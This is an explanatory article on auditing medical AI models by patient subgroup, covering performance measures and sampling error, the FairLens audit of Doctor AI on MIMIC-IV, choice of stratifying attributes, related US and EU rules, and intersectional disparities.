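# Auditing medical AI by patient subgroup: forming, ranking and testing intersectional groups when samples are small

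## What a subgroup audit is, with one audit from start to finish

A subgroup audit checks how an AI model performs in separate groups of patients. The auditor takes records with known outcomes, divides the patients by characteristics such as gender, ethnicity, age or type of health insurance, measures the model's errors in each group and ranks the groups to see where the model does worst. These characteristics are called stratifying attributes. A group defined by one attribute, such as all women, is a marginal group. A group that combines two or more, such as Asian women on Medicaid (US public insurance for people on low incomes), is an intersectional group.

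Machine-learning researchers often call a subgroup audit a disaggregated evaluation. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses that term for assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. The paper avoids the word "audit" because in other industries an audit is an official examination with agreed parties and duties, and it covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. Medical papers tend to use "subgroup audit" for the measurement alone. The practice has a precedent in drug regulation, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

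### Why a good average is not enough

An overall score counts every patient once, so it depends mostly on the largest groups. In an extreme case from Barocas and colleagues, 90 of 100 people belong to group A and 10 to group B. A model that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B has an accuracy of 90%.

Real cases are less extreme but can come close. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a medical imaging model that had an accuracy of 0.89 in one subgroup, men with a high body mass index. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, was 0.10 in this subgroup, so it missed about nine in ten of the men who had the condition. Accuracy was still high because few of the men were ill (roughly 7 in 100, as implied by the published figures), and a model that clears nearly everybody is right about most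 of those who are well. The sensitivity estimate also had a margin of plus or minus 0.10, as large as the estimate itself.

In *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* (2026), a model built on data from an HIV drug trial missed 75% of deaths among women and 33% among men. The gap may be cause for alarm, but fractions as simple as three quarters and one third can also come from a handful of deaths, so the percentages mean little without the counts.

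### The counts behind the measures

The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through its results for 894 women. At the commonly recommended threshold, the model flags every woman with an estimated risk of 10% or more.

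| | Model flags the patient | Model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumour | 414 | 20 | 434 |
| Benign tumour | 164 | 296 | 460 |

The 434 women in the top row are the positives, the patients who have the condition. Sensitivity is 414/434, or 0.95. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags, which is 164/460, or 0.36. Accuracy combines both rows and is (414 + 296)/894, or 0.79. Each measure has its own denominator, which matters once an auditor divides patients into subgroups. In a group of 200 women, six of whom have malignant tumours, the auditor can measure accuracy on all 200 but sensitivity on only six.

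Sensitivity and the false positive rate change with the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. The AUROC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. It measures discrimination, which is the model's ability to put patients in the right order. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect; ADNEX reached 0.91.

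The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. Calibration, which the AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have the condition. A crude check divides the number of cases observed by the number the model predicted. For ADNEX the ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. *RISED* (2026), a framework for checking medical models before use, warns that a model can appear well calibrated overall and still be poorly calibrated within a group. Risks that are too low in one group can cancel out risks that are too high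 in another.

All these figures come from a sample of patients. Another 434 women with malignant tumours would have produced a slightly different sensitivity. The difference between a measured result and the true value that arises because the auditor observed only some patients is sampling error, and the standard error is its typical size. For a proportion p measured on n patients,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

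For the ADNEX sensitivity, the standard error is 0.01. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side, here from 0.93 to 0.97. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity. Smaller groups have wider intervals because the formula divides by the square root of n. A sensitivity of 0.80 has an interval of 0.76 to 0.84 when measured on 400 positives, and about 0.62 to 0.98 when measured on 20, though the formula is only a rough guide with so few patients.

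When there is no simple formula for a measure's confidence interval, analysts often use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from their existing patients, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, then recompute the measure and repeat. Van Calster and colleagues did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results, which gave a confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.93 for the AUROC of ADNEX.

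Intervals make a subgroup result much easier to judge. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) includes an audit of a model that uses data from the first six hours of an intensive care stay to predict death within 30 days. The AUROC was 0.897 overall and 0.853 in the 1,840 patients aged 80 or older, with an interval of 0.829 to 0.875. That interval lies below the overall value, so sampling error alone is a poor explanation for the gap. The intervals for smaller groups in the same audit included the overall value, so the evidence for a real difference in those groups is much weaker.

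### FairLens and the data it ran on

*FairLens* (Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues, 2021) describes a complete audit of a medical model by intersectional group. The tool is for a technically trained hospital expert who wants to examine a commercial model before the hospital adopts it. The expert cannot see the model's code, weights or training data, but can feed it patient histories and collect its predictions. The method has six stages: stratification, scoring, ranking, inspection, explanation and a summary report.

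The purchase was hypothetical, and Doctor AI, a neural network that other researchers had published in 2016, stood in for the commercial product. It takes the sequence of diagnosis codes from a patient's past hospital visits as input and predicts the diagnoses of the next visit. It can also predict medications and the time of the next visit, but the audit did not examine those predictions.

MIMIC-IV, a free research database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, served as the hospital's archive. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes records from 2008 to 2019 for patients who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit. The insurance field has three values: Medicaid, Medicare (the public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over) and "Other", which accounts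 for 53% of hospital admissions. The diagnoses are standard billing codes, which trained staff assigned after reading the doctors' signed notes. FairLens therefore compared the model with what the hospital had coded for payment, and Panigutti and colleagues accept that such codes can misstate a patient's condition.

Panigutti and colleagues used an early release of the database that still contained infants. The later release that Johnson and colleagues describe leaves out anyone younger than 18 at the first visit. *M3* (2026), a paper on querying the database in ordinary language, reports that the current release, version 3.1, covers about 364,600 people and 546,000 hospitalisations.

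Doctor AI predicts from past visits, so Panigutti and colleagues restricted the data to patients with at least two admissions. This left 43,697 patients and 164,411 admissions, with about 11 diagnosis codes per admission. They used 80% of the patients to train and tune the model and kept the remaining 8,739 for the audit. They measured overall performance before dividing the patients into groups. When the model could list 30 diagnosis categories for a visit, the list contained 71% of those on record. With 10 categories, it contained 48%.

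### Stratify and score

The audit grouped patients by four attributes: gender, ethnicity, age band and insurance type. The first three are standard. Panigutti and colleagues added insurance as a stand-in for socioeconomic status, which hospital databases rarely record. The model received none of the four as input. An auditor can fix an attribute or leave it open, so "men on Medicare" includes every age and ethnicity. The combinations produced 340 groups, from broad groups defined by one attribute to narrow ones defined by all four.

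These groups are made up of visits. A patient's age band or insurance can change between admissions, so each visit after the first counts as a separate case. First visits are excluded because the model has no history to work from. A group of 23 cases may therefore contain fewer than 23 people. Patients in the database averaged almost four admissions, and one had 146.

Each group then received a disparity score, which shows how far its result lies from a chosen comparison. FairLens compares each group with perfect prediction, whereas other methods compare a group with another group or with the average. It uses the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The model's predicted diagnoses for a group can be pictured as a row of heaps of earth, one per diagnosis category, with taller heaps for more common categories. The diagnoses on record form a second row. The Wasserstein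 distance is the least work needed to turn the first row into the second, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it is carried. The score is zero if the rows match and high if the model predicts far too much hypertension and far too little heart valve disease.

The choice suits a model that predicts many diagnoses at once, but the score compares the mix of diagnoses across a whole group, so it can miss errors about individual patients. If the model predicts hepatitis for one patient in a group when a different patient has it, the predicted mix still matches the actual mix, even though the model is wrong about both patients.

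The published scores are also relative. *eXplainable AI for trustworthy healthcare applications* (Panigutti, 2022), a doctoral thesis that reprints the audit, charts raw distances from about 0.0004 to 0.0016. The ranking uses normalised values, with the worst group in that run at 1.00. A score of 1.00 therefore doesn't mean that the model failed completely for that group.

### Rank, with size taken into account

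In the plain ranking, the highest score went to a group of 23 cases, all Asian women aged 25 to 45 on Medicaid. But a plot of scores against group size showed that scores varied more among smaller groups. Panigutti and colleagues warned that high scores in small groups could occur by chance, and they took two precautions.

One approach was to sort the groups into bins by size and report the worst in each. In a single list, noisy results from tiny groups can rank above a smaller but more consistent problem that affects thousands of visits. Binning compares groups of similar size, such as 60 with 90 or 3,500 with 4,500.

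| Size bin (visits) | Group with the highest score in the bin | Visits | Disparity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–50 | Asian women aged 25–45 on Medicaid | 23 | 1.00 |
| 50–100 | Women over 65 of "other" ethnicity on Medicare | 70 | 0.84 |
| 100–200 | Women over 65 of "other" ethnicity | 111 | 0.84 |
| 200–400 | Asian patients over 65 | 286 | 0.88 |
| 400–800 | All Asian patients | 657 | 0.83 |
| 800–1,500 | White men over 65 with "Other" insurance | 1,082 | 0.86 |
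| 1,500–3,000 | White men over 65 on Medicare | 2,783 | 0.86 |
| 3,000–5,000 | White men over 65 | 3,894 | 0.86 |
| 5,000–24,446 | White patients over 65 on Medicare | 5,679 | 0.86 |

Patients over 65 rank first in seven of the nine bins, and Panigutti and colleagues concluded that the model often seems to misdiagnose older patients. Because some of these rows count the same visits, the table supports one broad result about older patients rather than seven separate findings. The 3,894 visits by white men over 65 include the 2,783 on Medicare and the 1,082 with "Other" insurance from the two rows above, which leaves 29 on Medicaid. The 70 visits in the second row are also among the 111 in the third.

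The other precaution was a bootstrap band. For each group size, Panigutti and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of that many cases from the audit data, ignoring gender, ethnicity, age and insurance, and scored each set. The results show how scores vary at that size when demographics play no part. On the charts, a line marks the median random score, a light band covers the middle 50% and a darker band covers 95%. The bands are wide for small groups and narrow for large ones. A group above the dark band scores higher than nearly all random sets of its size.

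All nine groups in the table, including the group of 23, lie above the band. This is stronger evidence than the raw ranking, but it needs careful interpretation for both large and small groups. For a group with thousands of visits, the band is so narrow that almost any real difference from patients overall will put the group outside it, even a difference too small to matter in treatment. For a small group, the comparison is fair if the group was picked in advance, but the auditor looked at 340 groups, and some of those would lie above the band by chance.

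### Inspect and explain

A high score doesn't show which diagnoses went wrong, so the auditor picks a group to inspect, and FairLens subtracts the frequency of each diagnosis on record from its frequency in the predictions. It then lists the three most over-predicted and the three most under-predicted diagnoses.

For their worked example, Panigutti and colleagues chose the 286 visits by Asian patients over 65, which combined a high score with a fair size, rather than the group of 23. The model over-predicted general entries such as high blood pressure and "unclassified" in this group, as it did in others. The diagnoses it most under-predicted were hepatitis, certain joint disorders and heart valve disorders. Heart valve disorders caught the researchers' attention because they can be severe enough to need surgery. The differences are small in absolute terms. The frequency of heart valve disorders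 was 0.007 lower in the predictions than in the records.

The explanation stage looks for patterns in the histories of the misjudged patients. The model had wrongly left out heart valve disorders for 19 patients. For each, a program called DoctorXAI produced a rule that explains the error using earlier diagnoses, with thresholds for how recently each one appeared. A second program, GlocalX, merged the 19 rules into five, and FairLens translated the result into sentences for the summary report. For 13 of the 19 patients, the stated reason was one a doctor could use: the last visit had no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. Five more patients fell under a single rule with eleven conditions, including a rare skin lymphoma, a history of colon polyps and a do-not-resuscitate order. That list has no obvious clinical meaning, and the rule may simply describe those five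 patients. Panigutti concedes in the thesis that the explanations might be challenging for non-technical users.

### A test with a planted failure

Nobody knows the true failures of Doctor AI, so auditing it cannot show whether FairLens finds them. Panigutti and colleagues therefore introduced a failure deliberately. They removed 90% of the patients with "Other" insurance from the training data and trained a new version of the model on the rest. They also trained a baseline version on a random sample of the same size, so that a shortage of data alone could not explain any difference. Then they ran the audit on both versions.

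The standard measures barely changed. With 30 predicted categories, the baseline model identified 68.3% of recorded diagnoses and the biased version 67.1%. Within the insurance groups, the usual measures also stayed almost constant or fell slightly. The disparity score for patients with "Other" insurance, however, clearly rose. Their groups' mean rank, where 1 is worst, moved from 111 to 94, while the Medicare groups went from 108 to 119 and the Medicaid groups from 144 to 155. "Other" therefore replaced Medicare as the worst-ranked insurance type.

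So the score detected a failure that the usual measures largely missed, which was the purpose of the test. It is less clear how far the result carries over to small groups. A loss of 90% is drastic, and a shift of 17 places among about 340 groups is a moderate response to it. The removal also took nearly all children under 15 out of the training data, and the top of the new ranking went to ten visits by white girls under 15 with "Other" insurance, so the planted bias involved age as well as insurance. Above all, "Other" is a very large category in this hospital, and detecting that a model has become worse for a group of that size is a different task from deciding whether anything can be concluded from 23 visits.

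### What the tool leaves to people

Panigutti and colleagues intend FairLens to help human auditors find groups that deserve a closer look. The auditor then decides whether a flagged difference is a fairness problem or has a sound medical reason. They also say the tool cannot identify the source of an error, which might be the training data, the learning algorithm or the way the designers framed the prediction task. An outside auditor with no access to any of these cannot separate them. If the audit data come from a hospital that has treated or coded one group differently in the past, a gap between prediction and record may reflect the hospital's conduct.

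The make-up of a group can also make its performance results misleading. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (2026) examines a model that predicts persistent opioid use after surgery. The model performed substantially better in Black patients, who were under 5% of the sample, than in white patients. The advantage shrank when the researchers compared Black and white patients with similar characteristics, so part of it had come from differences in who was in each group.

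Barocas and colleagues would call FairLens an exploratory evaluation, because it searches widely and yields candidate groups. A confirmatory evaluation starts from a stated hypothesis about a few groups and has a design strict enough to settle it. Barocas and colleagues judge most well-known disaggregated evaluations to be exploratory.

### The group of 23

The preprint of *FairLens* (Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier audit of Doctor AI on the same database, with a different split between training and audit patients. The worst group in that audit was Black men aged 15 to 25 on Medicaid, with 16 cases. Asian women aged 25 to 45 on Medicaid, who topped the ranking in the published audit, were not among the four groups the preprint listed as worst. Parts of the method also changed between the two versions, so the published audit was not an exact repetition. Both audits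 found a tendency to misdiagnose patients over 65, but they ranked different groups as worst.

However, the score for the 23 cases did exceed the bootstrap band. If the model really does fail young Asian women on Medicaid, dismissing the result because the group is small would leave them with a faulty tool, and problems in small groups would never be investigated. But the score may instead reflect who happened to be admitted, and perhaps a few women who were admitted repeatedly, in which case a hospital that acted on it would be correcting a fault that does not exist.

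## Choosing the attributes that divide patients

An audit by predefined groups can find failures only in the groups its designers defined. Before scoring anything, Panigutti and colleagues chose to use insurance as an attribute and to set age boundaries at 25 and 45. These choices helped create the group of 23 women that FairLens ranked first. If they had set the boundaries at 30 and 50, or left out insurance as an attribute, many of these women would have been in different groups, and a different group might have ranked first.

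### Grounds for choosing an attribute

Many audits start with the attributes protected by law. Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act, as summarised in the Federal Register (2026), prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The list does not include insurance or income.

An auditor may also choose an attribute because health or care is already known to differ between the groups it defines. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) used the records of 129,633 patients at Stanford Medicine. Long hospital stays were more common among Black patients than in other groups, and deaths in hospital rose with age. Such a difference is a reason to audit by that attribute, but it is not evidence of model error, because a model that predicts more deaths among older patients may be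 correct.

A more specific reason to divide patients by an attribute is a plausible cause of model error linked to it. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, can read too high in patients of colour, according to *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A model that uses those readings could underestimate how ill these patients are, even if race is not among its inputs.

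Medical histories can cause the same trouble. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, a colorectal cancer risk score that ignored race underestimated risk for Black participants. Family history is an important predictor of this cancer, but a blank family history field is weaker evidence of low risk when the doctor may not have asked or the patient may not know. Adding race made the score better at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk Black participants and put more Black participants in the high-risk group. An auditor who knew how the hospital collected family histories could have suspected the problem before measuring the score's performance.

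The hospital must also have recorded the attribute, and in practice this often determines which attributes are tested. An auditor who starts from the database columns will test whatever is easy to test, while one who first considers how the model could make errors may find that the hospital never recorded the important attribute.

### What audits of protected traits overlook

Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024 and counted the attributes each one used.

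| Attribute | Studies that used it, out of 73 |
|---|---|
| Sex | 49 |
| Race or ethnicity | 47 |
| Age | 26 |
| Region or nationality | 7 |
| Insurance | 6 |
| Income | 5 |
| Education | 5 |
| Disability | 0 |
| English proficiency | 0 |

Demographic attributes appeared in 90% of the studies, socioeconomic ones in 19% and clinical ones, such as other illnesses or tumour size, in 14%. Only 5% used features of the hospital or its equipment, such as the make of scanner. Mahamadou and colleagues suggest that missing data may partly explain this pattern. Legal protection alone does not explain it, because disability is also legally protected.

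The clinical share is probably an underestimate for medical AI as a whole, because the search required the phrase "bias mitigation" and a paper that reports results by disease stage may not use any fairness terms.

Mahamadou and colleagues also interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools under consideration at Stanford Health Care, and asked which groups each tool might harm. They identified 11 groups, most of them clinical or socioeconomic.

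One tool, which the paper calls LabAlert, predicts whether a patient's next laboratory result will be stable, so that doctors can skip unnecessary blood tests. One clinician worried about patients who had recently bled and were restarting anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots), because they would need several days of monitoring even if their haemoglobin looked stable. Another clinician named patients on dialysis, whose results fluctuate, and could not think of any way the tool would be unfair to racial minorities.

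HeartRead looks for signs of a rare thickening of the heart muscle in electrocardiograms. One of its developers pointed out that a pattern suggesting disease in someone of northern European ancestry can be normal in a young Black athlete. This group is defined by race, age and athletic training, and few hospital databases record athletic training.

Patients and clinicians raised limited English as a concern for SendOff, which predicts readmission within 30 days of discharge. Someone who cannot read the discharge instructions may take the wrong medicine and return to hospital, and a model with no information about language would miss that risk.

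These were unmeasured suspicions from one health system. The exception was a SendOff developer's report that earlier versions had performed worse for several groups, including frail patients and patients with diabetes. Still, most of the suspicions come with a mechanism that an auditor can check.

Mahamadou and colleagues also cite an evaluation of a breast cancer screening system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. The system performed similarly across race, ethnicity and age, but worse in some groups defined by imaging features and pathology. Auditors who checked only demographic groups would have missed these weaknesses.

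### Insurance as a stand-in for income

US hospitals record who pays for each stay, so auditors who lack income data often use Medicaid coverage as a rough sign of poverty.

The sign is rough because people can qualify in other ways. HHS lists disability and pregnancy as other grounds for Medicaid, and disability as another ground for Medicare. A Medicaid group of women aged 25 to 45, like the one in FairLens, may therefore include many who qualified through pregnancy. If a model does badly in that group, the cause could be poverty, or it could be pregnancy, which changes many laboratory values and vital signs.

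The "Other" category in MIMIC-IV is even less informative about income. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) gives a finer breakdown for 28,032 Black and white intensive care patients in a version of MIMIC: 15,195 had public insurance, 12,562 had private insurance and 275 paid for themselves. If "Other" combines private insurance and self-pay, about one in fifty of its patients is a self-payer, and many self-payers have no insurance. A model could fail for most of them with little effect on the result for "Other".

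Insurance type also varies with age. Most Americans join Medicare at 65, whatever their income, so comparing Medicare patients with Medicaid patients largely means comparing old with young. A poor 70-year-old usually has both Medicare and Medicaid, but a field with room for one insurer may show only Medicare, which hides the patient's poverty. In FairLens, almost none of the visits by white men over 65 fell under Medicaid. An auditor using insurance as a sign of income should compare insurance types within an age band, although the Medicaid group may be almost empty for patients over 65.

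Insurance type fails as a proxy for socioeconomic status in countries with universal public cover, because everyone has the same insurer or the insurance field shows only who bought extra private cover. British researchers often use the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood instead, though not everyone in a poor neighbourhood is poor. Mahamadou and colleagues note that other divisions may matter more elsewhere, such as caste in South Asia, or language and the urban-rural divide in Africa.

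### Ethnicity, coarse and sometimes wrong

US records usually sort race into a few broad categories, so an Indian patient and a Chinese patient both typically appear as "Asian". Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, tested whether such categories hide differences in how well risk scores perform. They took about 418,000 emergency department visits with detailed race data, divided them into 26 narrow groups and checked five clinical risk scores on three outcomes.

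Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the scores' performance often varied more among the narrow groups within one race category than between the broad categories. An "Asian" result can therefore average one group for which the score works well with another for which it works badly.

Few hospitals could repeat the exercise, which averaged about 16,000 visits per narrow group, although the groups were surely unequal in size. Splitting the Asian patients in the FairLens audit by country of origin would have left very small groups even before adding age or insurance. A hospital with few patients may have to report the broad category, and should then say which communities that category covers.

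The rules for assigning patients to categories differ too. The Stanford study classified every patient with Hispanic ethnicity as Hispanic and everyone else by recorded race. It therefore counted a Black Hispanic woman as Hispanic, while a hospital that sorted by race first would count her as Black. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a review of 60 papers on algorithmic fairness that found 14 different schemes of racial categories, none of which matched the US census. They also cite evidence that a small change in definition can double a measured disparity.

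Race and ethnicity fields also contain errors. Error rates vary between hospitals because accuracy depends on whether staff asked the patient, guessed or copied an older entry. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), a paper on measuring disparities with unreliable group labels, cites a data brief on inaccuracies in Medicare's race and ethnicity data that make health disparities harder to assess. It also cites a report that such data were "largely incomplete" for members of managed care plans.

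Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 0.60 in a small group and 0.80 in everyone else, and that a share e of the positives recorded in the small group really belong elsewhere. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the model's errors, then

measured sensitivity = (1 − e) × 0.60 + e × 0.80.

With e at 0.25 the result is 0.65, so the auditor sees a gap of 0.15 instead of 0.20. In general the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − e, as long as the comparison group is large enough that a few misplaced patients don't affect its result. But the errors may be related to the model's performance. Staff may be more likely to guess the race of patients who are too ill to answer, and the model may perform differently for those patients. The measured gap can then be smaller or larger than the true one.

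### Age bands and where to cut them

Age is usually the most reliable of the four attributes, but it is recorded as a number, so auditors have to choose age bands. The Stanford study used 18–29, 30–44, 45–64 and 65–89.

The adult intensive care patients in *Write It Like You See It* can show what a cut-point does. There were 22,537 of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 in every patient under 75 and 0.65 in everyone older, and that positives are spread evenly over the ages. An auditor who splits the adults into two groups would get these results:

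| Older group starts at | Patients in the older group | Sensitivity in the older group | Gap from younger adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 16,111 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 65 | 11,779 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 75 | 7,282 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The model is the same in all three rows. A cut at age 55 more than halves the gap because it groups the patients the model fails with 8,829 patients aged 55 to 74, for whom it works normally. The intensive care audit in the previous section found a clear gap in patients aged 80 or older, which a single band for everyone over 65 would have diluted.

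Narrower age bands leave fewer patients in each. Only 623 of these adults were aged 18 to 24, against 3,250 aged 18 to 44. If the auditor tries several cut-points and reports the one with the largest gap, some of that gap will be chance. It is safer to fix the bands beforehand and give a reason for each boundary, such as a change in treatment guidelines. A boundary at 65 is convenient in the United States, but the older band then overlaps almost completely with Medicare coverage. Plotting the model's error against age in years, before banding, helps show whether the bands would hide a steep change.

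### Recorded sex and gender identity

The "gender" field in a database often contains only "male" or "female", as it did in the Stanford study. It may reflect the sex on a birth certificate, the marker on an identity document or what a receptionist assumed. These agree for most patients but may differ for a transgender patient, and an auditor cannot tell from the field alone which one was recorded.

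Whether the audit needs sex or gender, and which measure of it, depends on how the auditors suspect the model makes errors. If the model relies on haemoglobin, whose normal range differs between men and women partly because of hormones, then biological sex and any hormone treatment are relevant. If it relies on clinical notes, and doctors describe the same pain differently in women, the gender that the doctor perceived may be more important. An audit with only a single two-valued field can report results by that field, which it should call "recorded sex". It cannot support any conclusion about transgender or non-binary patients, because both groups include them without identifying them.

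### Values that change and values that are missing

FairLens counted each visit separately because a patient's age band and insurance can change between visits. The Stanford study instead drew one admission at random for each patient who had several. This gave every patient one value per attribute and counted each patient once, but it discarded the other admissions.

An auditor should use each attribute's value from when the model made its prediction. For example, hospitals sometimes help uninsured patients enrol in Medicaid during a stay, and a longer stay leaves more time to do it. If the database keeps only the insurance at discharge, the Medicaid group will include extra long-stay patients, and a model that predicts length of stay may seem to perform poorly for Medicaid patients for that reason alone. Recorded race can also differ between visits, so the auditor needs a rule for choosing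 one value, such as the most frequent entry, and should report how many patients the rule affected.

Some patients have no recorded value for an attribute. At Stanford, the small group whose race was "unknown" had a higher death rate than other patients. The study did not explain this, but staff may have had no chance to ask people who arrived unconscious or died soon after arriving.

Dropping these patients is therefore risky. If 5% of patients have no recorded race and die at twice the rate of the rest, leaving them out removes nearly 10% of the deaths, which are the positive cases for a model that predicts death. Merging them into "Other" keeps the deaths, but the death rate for that category then doesn't describe any ethnic group. Keeping "unknown" as a separate group is usually better. Auditors can't tell from a poor result in that group which community is affected, but they do learn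 that the model fails some real patients and that the results for the named groups are incomplete.

Analysts can also estimate missing race from surnames and first names, using methods cited in *De-Biasing the Bias*. The estimates are probabilities, and they bring back the labelling errors described above. The methods also work poorly for groups whose names are common in other groups.

### What rules and guidance asked for in December 2026

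The most direct US rule is section 92.210 of the regulations under Section 1557. According to AGORA's text of *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, hospitals and other covered organisations must not discriminate through tools that support decisions about patient care. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

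The duty to search thus depends on the model's inputs. A tool that doesn't use race as an input could be exempt from this duty, although the general ban would still apply. Such a tool can still perform worse for Black patients, as the colorectal cancer score did.

The rule doesn't require a subgroup audit. The letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights lists audits of real-world performance as one of several ways to reduce risk, alongside staff training and written policies. It suggests identifying risky tools by checking whether their output varies with the recorded race, sex or age. That check would find nothing wrong with a race-blind model. The letter also says the office expects more of large hospitals than of small providers, and that it may scrutinize the use of race more closely than the use of age, which more often has a sound clinical purpose.

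These duties have applied since May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the wider rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the provisions listed as void in the Federal Register notice of June 2026, and according to that notice the rest of the rule remains in force.

A separate change weakened the legal force of an audit result. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for disparate impact (unintended discriminatory effects) under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, notes that the change applies only to Title VI.

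Hospitals that want to know which groups a vendor tested will soon have to ask for this information in their contracts. Since January 2025, certified health record software has had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool it supplies, including the tool's intended population, its training data and how the developer validated it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a rule the government finalised in October 2026 removes this requirement from 28 December.

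For AI in medical devices, the main US document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it recommends what manufacturers should submit to the agency and how they should design and maintain such devices. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* adds that the FDA increasingly expects developers to validate performance across representative populations. The FDA has put the final version on its "B-list", the guidance it plans to issue if resources permit. Even the final version would be a recommendation, and many decision-support tools built into health records fall outside FDA device review.

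EU law may prevent an auditor from using some patient attributes, because it gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health. Article 4a of the EU AI Act, *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, permits the use of these data where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

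The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, introduced the article. It extended an existing permission for the makers of high-risk systems to the organisations that use those systems, such as hospitals, and to other AI systems. The text expressly states that this wider group has no new duty to look for bias. Makers of high-risk systems do have such a duty, but the same regulation postponed it to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, which include medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The ban on passing the data to others may make it harder for hospitals to pool patients from small groups.

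The STANDING Together recommendations, which an international group of researchers, clinicians and patient representatives published in December 2024, are voluntary but come closest to a method for choosing groups. They ask developers to identify in advance the groups at risk of harm in the setting where the tool will operate, without prescribing a universal list, and then to report how the tool performs for those groups. They also ask dataset owners to document how they collected and categorised each attribute and which groups are missing. An auditor needs that information to interpret a label such as "Asian" or "Other".

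## Forming and counting intersectional groups

The case for checking combined groups separately comes from employment law. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) examined how US courts handled discrimination claims by Black women. In one case, five Black women sued General Motors over seniority-based layoffs. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs. The court found no sex discrimination, because General Motors had hired white women before 1964. It also dismissed the race discrimination claim, suggesting that the women join another race discrimination case, and refused to let them sue as Black women. It feared that allowing this would create many new protected classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

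Crenshaw replied that Black women's experience of discrimination sometimes resembles that of white women, sometimes that of Black men, and sometimes combines the two. It can also be specific to Black women rather than the sum of race and sex discrimination. Crenshaw called the problem intersectionality.

The same article describes a case against Hughes Helicopters in which the court let the plaintiff use figures only for Black women, then noted that promoting just two of them to supervisor would have produced the expected number. Crenshaw pointed out that a group this small may never yield a statistically significant result.

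### More than the sum of two gaps

Health researchers have turned Crenshaw's point into arithmetic. Suppose a model misses these shares of the patients who have a condition (the figures are invented):

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 18% |
| Women | 15% | 35% |

Compared with white men, white women have a gap of 5 points and Black men a gap of 8. If the gaps added up (an additive disparity), the model would miss 10 + 5 + 8 = 23% of Black women with the condition. It misses 35%, so the disparity is more than additive, with an excess of 12 points.

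*Intersectional equity in health care*, a Swedish study of gender, education and the use of care, calls the gap between the doubly disadvantaged and the doubly advantaged group the joint disparity. Here it is 25 points. Subtracting the two single-attribute gaps leaves 12 points, which is the excess intersectional disparity. *Disparities in fruit and vegetable intake* adds that the combined disadvantage can also be smaller than the sum of the two single disadvantages, or that only one attribute may matter. Regression models extend the same test to more attributes.

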